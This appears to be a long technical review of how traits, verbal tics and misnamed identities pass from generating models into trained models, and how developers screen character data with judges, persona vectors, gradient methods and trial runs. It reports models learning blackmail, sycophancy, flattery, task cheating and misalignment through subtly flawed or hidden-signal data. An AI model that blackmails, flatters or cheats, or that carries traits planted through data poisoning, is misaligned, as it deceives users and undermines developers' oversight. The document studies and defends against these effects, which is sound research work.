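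Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a cleaner comparison, which used the same 10,000 prompts with answers from several models. Gemini 3 Flash learned to blackmail, and to doubt that the year was 2026, roughly in line with how often the model that wrote the answers did so. The distress it expressed did not vary noticeably with the model that wrote the answers. Google DeepMind counts the result as evidence against subliminal learning, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the answering model that looks related to Flash, had different starting weights. Blackmail seems to have come with Gemini's readiness to play roles, since replacing Gemini's answers to role-play prompts, about 5% of the data, with another model's answers largely prevented it.

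### Choosing a generating model

A developer who picks a generating model with the same starting weights as the trained model may therefore pass on traits that no reader could find in the text. Some of these traits might be desirable. For example, even answers about spreadsheets from a caring model might make the trained model slightly more caring. But faults could be passed on too. Cloud and colleagues worry about models that have learned to cheat on tasks and then write reasoning used to train other models. An older assistant with that habit could pass it on while writing conversations about candor for a successor built on the same base model. All of this is inference, because none of these experiments used data written to teach a character.

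Generating the conversations with an unrelated model avoids most of the hidden patterns, but the trained model can still pick up traits from the content and style. Nemotron, for example, learned blackmail from an unrelated model. Text from another model can also reduce the trained model's abilities more, as happened when GPT-4.1 rewrote answers for De la Fuente and Conmy's small Qwen model.

In the preference stage, Maiya and colleagues used responses from GLM, which is unrelated to the three models they trained, so its visible habits are a bigger concern than hidden patterns. In the second stage, the generating model differed from the learner only in its system prompt, so any hidden transfer should mainly have reinforced the constitution, as the researchers wanted. A model that learns only from itself is unlikely to pick up a fault it does not already have, unless the prompt causes one.

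The choice of judge may matter for the same reason. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only on its own answers, scored by an LLM judge, could still acquire a hidden trait of the judge under some conditions. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that generates no new text. From an existing preference dataset, it selects the pairs for which a prompt about loving owls most increases a model's preference for the better answer. Training on these pairs made a model mention owls more often. Claude's rankings of answers used to train Claude could have a similar effect, though nobody has published a test of this.

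For most purposes, the best generating model is probably a relative of the model being trained that the developer has tested thoroughly and would be content to see copied. If the only available relative has a known fault, an unrelated model is safer, as long as someone checks its text for visible problems.

### An experiment with character data

A researcher could test the inference about relatives with two unrelated base models of similar size, such as a Qwen and a Llama. The researcher would make two versions of each, one ordinary and one trained to flatter people, with the flattery equally strong in both families. All four versions would write playful answers to the same factual questions, under the same constitution, and the researcher would remove every answer with a trace of praise or easy agreement. The researcher would then train fresh copies of both base models on each of the four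 datasets, making eight trained models. Users would show each trained model weak poems.

The test measures how much more a model flatters after training on conversations from a flattering model than after training on conversations from the ordinary version of that model. Comparing two versions of one generating model removes the effect of most habits they share, such as frequent use of lists. Suppose the difference were 15 points when the generating and trained models had the same base model and 5 points when they did not (invented figures). Content and style that any model can learn from would then explain about 5 points, and the shared starting weights would explain the other 10. If people and unrelated models could not tell the flattering model's answers from the ordinary version's, it would be hard to attribute those 10 points to visible style.

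The tests should also cover neighboring traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared sets of 30 options, such as colors, and found that some other option gained more than the generating model's own favorite in 75% of cases. For example, a generating model whose favorite was emerald could promote green more than emerald. Similarly, a generating model that flatters might produce a model that is overly deferential or reluctant to give bad news, which a test for flattery alone would miss.

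The same design could show whether wanted traits pass through the hidden route. A caring model would write only code, and researchers would test how a model trained on that code treats someone in distress. Each comparison would need at least two training methods, one that uses a small adapter and one that changes all the weights, because the cat-loving model in Feng and colleagues' study had almost no influence under one method and a very strong influence under the other.

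## Verbal habits that spread from one model to its successors

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an earlier one wrote, so a persona quirk (a noticeable habit that no one specified) can outlast the model that first had it. For example, when Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13 in *Chunky Post-Training*, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

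Many quirks are verbal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Word counts alone can't identify a tic, because the word "goblin" belongs in advice about a fantasy game. They recommend reporting both how often an expression appears and how often it appears without good reason. If 40 of 10,000 answers mention goblins and 30 of those do so without good reason, the two rates are 0.4% and 0.3%.

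A quirk persists if the next model shows it at about the same rate on the same prompts, and it amplifies if the rate rises. The prompts have to be the same because total mentions can also rise when more users ask about a related topic, such as fantasy games.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models provide the best-documented case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

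Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of them came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

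The prompt could explain some of this, but the increase from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect the training. It compared the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions without the prompt increased by nearly the same proportion. The same proportional increase can be much smaller in absolute terms. If mentions rose from 2 to 6 per 100 answers under Nerdy and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 elsewhere (invented figures), both rates would triple, but few users outside Nerdy would notice.

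The researchers then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI attributes the tics to a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model writes more answers like them. Developers then use some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit.

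OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

Employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that a member of the Codex team confirmed the habit was one reason for the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users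 who want the habit back.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how often the words appeared and how mentions changed during training. It also examined which answers the reward favored and what the fine-tuning data contained. It inferred that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other modes, and that reused answers then strengthened it.

The rates rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is good evidence for the first inference, especially since other experiments have found behavior spreading between system prompts. But something else in the training could have raised both rates. The evidence for the second inference is weaker because OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples. GPT-5.5 may also have received the same reward as its predecessor, since its training began before anyone identified the problem.

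The drop in mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy is weak evidence of how the habit spread. Removing a mode that produced two-thirds of the mentions should cut the total by about two-thirds, whatever caused the rest.

Some independent evidence suggests that rewards can produce verbal habits. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of a small Llama model continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The version that had been through preference training used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, while the base model used it 0.6 times. The two versions also differed in other training, so the researchers tested whether people prefer such words. Raters recruited from countries like those where companies often hire people for this work were shown pairs of abstracts and preferred the one with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

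Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn a preference this slight into a strong habit. That is plausible, but the preference itself is uncertain. The effect is significant in their simplest test, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their regression accounts for differences between raters and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%, the rate expected by chance. Tested against 50%, the regression's figures give a z-score of about 1.5, which is not statistically significant.

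### Copying a trait for many generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendencies grow when it trains on its own text. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits: superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. Each model wrote answers or documents, which became the training data for the next. In the basic version, every new model started from the original weights, so only the text could carry the trait forward.

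An LLM judge scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

Amplification was rare. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but almost disappeared by the sixth round with 26 initial examples. Larger datasets made the copying more faithful, and mystical bliss could last for at least 20 rounds without growing. In the document experiments, which covered three of the traits, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials.

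The chat results were also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the later rounds from the same first model with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs.

Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The table compares the results when each round started from the original weights with those when it continued from the previous round's weights.

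| Training data | Starting from the original weights | Continuing from the previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No growth |
| Preference pairs | Almost no growth | Reliable growth for some traits |

In the last condition, superstitious optimism and bliss grew the most, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Neither preferences nor continued training alone was usually enough, although the researchers used only one small model to test continued training on documents.

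When a trait grew, the answers usually got worse. In one chat experiment, the superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Models that grew more sycophantic repeatedly used praise like "You're not just X, you're Y", so a verbal tic can develop as a trait grows. With preference training, the judge's coherence scores often stayed fairly high, but sentences became much shorter. One blissful answer included "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." A developer who checked only the coherence scores might not notice the change.

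### Copying and reward together

The two cases fit together if copying mostly preserves a habit and repeated reward adds to it. As a simplification, let $h_n$ be the percentage of answers that show the habit in generation $n$, $c$ the share of the habit that survives copying, and $r$ the percentage points that reward adds each time:

$$h_{n+1}=c\,h_n+r$$

If the habit starts at 1%, it stays there with perfect copying and no reward ($c=1$, $r=0$). With 80% copying and no reward, it falls to about 0.3% after five generations. With perfect copying and a reward that adds half a percentage point per generation, it reaches 3.5% after five generations. With 80% copying and the same reward, it rises and levels off near 2.5%.

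On this view, OpenAI needed both of its changes to training. Removing the reward sets $r$ to zero but leaves the habit in the data, and filtering the data lowers $c$.

The continued preference training that Roe and colleagues studied works like a repeated reward, because every round favors the latest model's answers over the original model's. When training restarts from the original weights, gains from earlier rounds carry over only through the training text.

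A reward can also spread a habit by affecting which of a model's answers are used to train the next one. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and a reward makes those answers 1.5 times as likely to be selected, about 1.5% of the next model's training examples will mention them. The next model could then mention goblins more often without receiving the reward. Roe and colleagues did not select answers this way in their copying experiments, and OpenAI does not say how it chose the answers it reused. GPT-5.5's increase could therefore have come from selection, from a reward during its own training, or from both.

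### Does the difference in scale matter?

Roe and colleagues trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, but on at most about a thousand new examples per round. They say their results may not hold for larger and more varied training. In their experiments, models copied more faithfully when trained on more data, which suggests that a habit would persist at a larger scale, but not that it would grow.

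The study's test was also too coarse to detect a habit like mentioning goblins. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin, a 175% rise would bring the rate to 2.75 in 1,000. A test of twelve questions would almost certainly miss that change, so the study cannot rule out that copying alone slowly increases the use of rare words.

Human writing in the training data could dilute a verbal habit, but people also pick up words from models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Even if a developer removed every model-written document, a new model could still learn the habit from human speech.

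A direct test would train four versions of one model: one with only the reward, one with only the creature examples, one with both, and one with neither. If goblins appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers from one version and 1.5 of every 1,000 from another, about 80,000 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### Models that give the wrong name

A model could also pick up the wrong name for itself from another model's text. If the generating model's answers include "I am ChatGPT", the trained model may learn to say the same. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this model identity confusion.

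A model can learn a name from very few examples. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, correctly said that Ai2 had made it, but also claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues traced the mistake to about 220 identity prompts among roughly 940,000 training examples. Those prompts were about Tülu itself, so Tülu did not pick up the name of a model that generated its training data.

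The best-known possible case is DeepSeek-V3. In December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer found that it called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* suggests that it probably learned this from text ChatGPT had written. That is plausible, but the text could have come from conversations people had posted online, so DeepSeek may not have used ChatGPT to generate training data.

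Other cases are equally hard to interpret. *I'm Spartacus* reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and that GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3. When a model from the Chinese company iFlytek appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, iFlytek attributed the similarity to comparable training datasets.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats a model's mistakes about its own identity as possible signs that it learned from another model's output. It found the most mistakes in GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, and almost none in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro. Base models made more of them than fine-tuned models. This suggests that some of the confusion comes from pretraining text, and that fine-tuning can correct a model's name without removing anything else it learned from another model.

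Some models can still be made to misidentify themselves. In *STEMMA* (2026), AI agents tried to cause this mistake, and their success rate ranged from 0% to 82% depending on the model. These were deliberate attacks, so the rates do not show how often users would see such mistakes.

None of these cases establishes both that a model misnamed itself and that the model it named had written its training data. Developers still guard against a model learning to call itself by the name of the model that wrote its training data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write training data for another model and removing "identity leaks" from the data before using it.

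## Checking generated character data before training

OpenAI could filter the word "goblin" out of its training data only after someone had noticed the model's habit of using it. Before training on 10,000 playful conversations, a developer would want to know whether they show the intended trait and, separately, whether training on them will change anything else. Training on Cloud and colleagues' lists of numbers passed on a love of owls that no reader could find in the lists, and training on Kutasov and colleagues' filtered honeypot transcripts barely improved the model.

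### Scoring the intended trait

Checking usually starts with an LLM judge because it can read every answer. The judge needs a rubric that describes the trait and explains what low and high scores mean. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to give each answer one score from 0 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence, and kept only answers that passed on both. It also found high agreement between the judge and human raters.

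People read too slowly to score a whole dataset, so they are most useful for checking the judge model on a random sample. A second model can also check the judge. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how wrong some math solutions were, and GPT-4.1 ranked a sample of 350 in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). This is a weaker check than human review because related models can share a bias, and that risk is greater when they rate warmth than when they rate math.

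A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot tell whether the dataset covers enough situations. To teach a model a single fact, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote 120 questions in eight categories, including advice, drafting and practical tasks, and used seven style instructions to vary the length and tone of the answers. A dataset for candor needs similar coverage, including situations where the candid answer is praise, because if every poem in the data is weak, a model can fit the data by criticizing all poems.

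Repetition also can't be seen in a single answer. The stock reassurance in *Constitutional AI* might have suited each conversation where it appeared. Counting common openings and phrases across the whole dataset is an easy way to find such repetition.

Judge scores can make the data worse if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. An answer with a joke in every sentence may score higher for playfulness than one with a single good joke, so this selection favors exaggeration. A developer could set a maximum score as well as a minimum, or ask the judge whether a playful person would joke this much in that situation.

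### A warm answer that flatters

Suppose a developer is generating conversations to train warmth. In one, a user says their poem about their late grandmother is ready to submit to a magazine and asks what the assistant thinks. The poem has several forced rhymes, but the generated reply (invented here) reads, "What a beautiful tribute. I can feel how much you loved her, and every reader will too. Send it today!" A judge asked only about warmth might reasonably score this reply 95 out of 100.

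Flattery needs a separate score. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which scores whether an answer validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without challenging it. This answer validates the user and accepts the premise that the poem is ready. It gives direct guidance, but the guidance is bad.

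A better answer would be: "I can feel how much you loved her, especially in the line about her coat. I'd wait before sending it, because the rhymes in the last two verses sound forced. Would you like to try them without rhyme?" This answer also validates the user's emotions, so a filter against validation would remove it along with the flattering one. Only the flattering answer accepts the premise. The judge has to read the poem to score this correctly, since "Send it today!" would be fair advice about a good poem.

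### Measuring what an answer would change

How much a model learns from an answer depends partly on what it would have written anyway. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one for flattery, a researcher would:

1. Write instructions that ask for flattery and others that ask for frankness.
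2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona.
3. Have a judge discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. Average the activations at one layer over each set of answers, and subtract the frank average from the flattering one.

The researcher can test the vector by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether its answers become more flattering.

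To screen a dataset, the researcher has the model answer each training prompt itself, without any special instruction. The projection difference measures how much further the training answers lie along the vector than the model's own answers:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\right]\cdot\hat v$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the training answer and $y_i'$ the model's own answer. $a$ is the average activation over an answer, and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1.

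Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the training answer about a weak poem has the activation (3, 4), its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.0. If the model's own answer has the activation (2, 1), its projection is 2.0, so the difference is 3.0. The table adds two more invented prompts.

| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
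|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a weak poem | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Write a birthday toast | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The average is 1.0, and nearly all of it comes from the poem. The toast has the highest projection, but training on it would add little flattery because the model already writes toasts that way.

Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because the situation strongly affects activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) put a model in about 950 situations and used its system prompt to give it different personas, three of them sycophantic. The persona affected activations much less than the situation did, so the researchers subtracted the activation of a neutral persona in the same situation.

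Chen and colleagues found that models showed more of a trait the further they moved along its persona vector during training, and that the projection difference predicted these changes before training. With real chat data, training on the samples with the highest projection difference strengthened the trait even after an LLM judge had removed samples that openly showed it. Some of the samples linked to hallucination, for instance, were answers to requests that didn't give the model enough information.

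A high score for one trait may reflect a different one. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the sycophancy direction tended to overlap with the power-seeking and confidence directions, so data that was merely confident could also score high for sycophancy.

### Same false fact, different effects

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this kind of screening on a difficult case in November 2026. They built two datasets for each of 12 false claims, such as the claim that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. For the first, they instructed the generating model to give incorrect answers based on the claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before training, so both datasets contained ordinary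 questions with confident, harmless-looking answers.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-27B on each dataset and asked it unrelated questions. The model gave more misaligned answers after training on the first kind of dataset for all 12 facts, and for 11 of the 12 on another set of test questions. This may be because models trained on the first kind were more likely to keep representing the true fact internally while stating the false one, according to measurements of their activations. The more strongly they did so, the more misaligned they became.

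Text filters did not detect the problem. On the seven facts the researchers screened, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. By comparison, both flagged more than 75% of the answers in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Persona vectors did somewhat better. Both false datasets projected further than matched datasets of true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected the falsehood. But the researchers also needed to tell the more harmful false dataset from the less harmful one. Of the eight directions they tried, only sycophancy separated the two on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Dishonesty separated them on four facts and manipulativeness on three. On some facts, the less harmful dataset projected further on evil and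 callousness.

*Knowingly Wrong* concludes in its main text that persona vectors cannot tell the two kinds of dataset apart, which is slightly too strong given the result for sycophancy. Still, a developer would have had no reason beforehand to trust the sycophancy vector over the evil vector. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also note that the sycophancy score might reflect their instruction to assert the claim without qualification, which is itself a request for compliance. The method also measures only traits someone chose in advance, so it cannot flag a problem that nobody anticipated.

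It also has no threshold that works for every subject. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, the projection on dishonesty generally rose as the answers got worse, but across all subjects it had almost no correlation (0.05) with how misaligned the trained models became. A developer should therefore compare a dataset with a matched control on the same subject rather than with a fixed cutoff.

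Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Looking for changes nobody named

Some methods search for differences without starting from a list of traits. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active in a dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. Another model described each group, and the researchers read examples to check the descriptions.

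Researchers applied this method to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained a Llama model on it. The predicted changes in the feature groups explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompts, the figure was 58%, perhaps because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The search found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests or going along with users' speculative ideas about physics, and the trained model became worse in both respects. A developer could search character data the same way, although someone would still have to recognize which differences are undesirable.

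*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to simulate training. The researchers average a model's activations over the training examples, add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and see how its answers change. This took about a fifth of the computing time of actual training. It predicted that one harmless-looking dataset would raise a model's preference for pandas from 13% to 26%, and the figure after training was 30%. It predicted a 22% preference for Ronald Reagan, but training produced 98%. For New York City, it predicted an increase from 76% to 83%, but the preference fell to 3%. The researchers reported the best result from a range of settings, and a developer couldn't have identified the best setting without already knowing the outcome of training.

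### Tracing behavior back to examples

Gradient-based methods estimate how a model's behavior would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* that projection difference is a simplified version of such a calculation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference, most of it spent generating the model's own answers, compared with 1,161 seconds with a standard gradient method, which also needs a compute-intensive preparation step.

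The extra computation can be worthwhile when the training data looks very different from the behavior it causes. For example, training on wrong math solutions can make a model express malice. In such cases, Kowal and colleagues found projection difference less reliable than gradient methods, and a version that skipped the model's own answers sometimes failed entirely. But that version did best on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Training on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same conversational ability as training on everything, with a harmfulness score about a third as high.

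Gradient methods are limited as a check before training because they usually trace a behavior that a trained model already shows, and that behavior may not exist yet. They are most useful after a trial training run.

### Small trial runs

In a trial run, a developer uses some of the data to train a version of the model that needs little compute, then gives it the behavioral tests planned for the final model. The trial measures the effects of training directly, so it can reveal an unexpected change if one of the tests covers it.

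In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used trial runs to compare ways of finding bad examples. They mixed 6,000 risky financial answers with 6,000 harmless ones, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked worst, and retrained the model.

| Method used to choose the removed examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None removed | 18.7% |
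| Random | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 12.2% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 0% |

The judge did best, but this was an easy case because the harm was visible in the text. Rosser and Lee then tried to remove broader habits that a model had picked up from ordinary assistant data, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, and removing the 10% ranked as most responsible didn't reduce the habit, whichever method ranked them. For most habits, targeted removal worked no better than random removal, with refusals as the main exception. Many of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone, perhaps because this training brought out an assistant persona the model already had. A trial run can therefore reveal a habit that filtering the data will not fix.

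Small runs can also miss effects that grow with the amount of data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied preference pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After training on these pairs, an OLMo model gave in 35% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

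An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones, which would not have predicted that training on these pairs makes a model more sycophantic. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had reduced compliance with harmful requests by using probes to find and remove the responsible examples. When Blank, Ying and colleagues tried this approach on sycophancy, removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect. The signal seemed to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, and the full effect appeared only with at least 75,000 pairs. A developer could run training trials on several amounts of data and check whether an unwanted trait is still growing at the largest.

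This result is a warning for Maiya and colleagues' design, in which one model also writes one side of every pair and another model writes the other. The trained model's rate of giving in could be predicted fairly well from the ratio between the two generating models' own rates, so a developer should test those models as well as read what they write.

The choice of test also matters. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with three other benchmarks, and its scores rose by only 2 to 4 points during preference training. Someone using only those benchmarks could have concluded the preference data was nearly harmless.

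| Method | Cost | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | One reading per answer | Visible flaws, including flattery and exaggeration | Patterns across answers and signals that aren't visible in the text |
| Projection difference | One generated answer per prompt, plus reading activations | Likely shifts in chosen traits, including some that a judge misses | Traits nobody chose, and some effects of data unlike the behavior it causes |
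| Gradient methods | About eight times as much as projection difference, plus preparation | Examples behind a known behavior | Behavior nobody has observed, and often habits with no small set of responsible examples |
| Small trial run | Training and testing a model | Any change that the tests cover | Effects that need more data or appear in untested situations |

### Steering during training

If a screen predicts an unwanted trait but the data is otherwise useful, a developer can try preventative steering, which means adding the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during training and removing it afterwards. If the training answers are flattering, for example, the vector already makes the model more flattering, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

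Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested this on a model that was learning 1,000 new facts. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent things. With preventative steering against hallucination, it invented things no more often than before training, and its accuracy reached 79%. Subtracting the vector when using the trained model limited invention equally well, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering hardly affected general knowledge.

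In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative persona steering affects safety. They trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, varying the strength of the steering. The models' general knowledge and coherence stayed nearly the same, but their responses to harmful requests changed.

Steering against hallucination made all three models much safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model, and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. But even at the strongest setting, the models scored at least 70% for hallucination, so steering affected refusals more than the trait it was meant to suppress. The hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may mostly have counteracted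 this.

The results for sycophancy were smaller and inconsistent. In Llama, steering raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but reduced compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, but results on a third benchmark improved. Each result comes from a single run, so some smaller differences may be noise. The audit still shows that developers who use steering have to repeat the safety tests, preferably on more than one benchmark. For character data, it would also be sensible to retest the wanted trait, because steering against flattery could reduce warmth if the directions for the two traits overlap.

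### What a clean screen justifies

If a dataset passes all these checks, a developer can reasonably believe that most of its answers show the intended trait and that flaws on the checklist are rare. The more answers people have read without finding a flaw, the lower the flaw rate they can be confident of. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, contrary examples did serious damage when they made up 2% of the data. Finding no flaws in a random sample of 100 answers could not rule out that rate, while finding none in 300 would put the upper limit at about 1%.

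A low projection difference adds some evidence that training won't greatly strengthen the measured traits in that model. The result may not apply to another model, because both the vector and the comparison answers come from the model that will be trained. None of these checks shows that other traits will stay the same, or that the model will show the intended trait in new situations. Passing the checks justifies a trial run, but the developer still has to test the final model.
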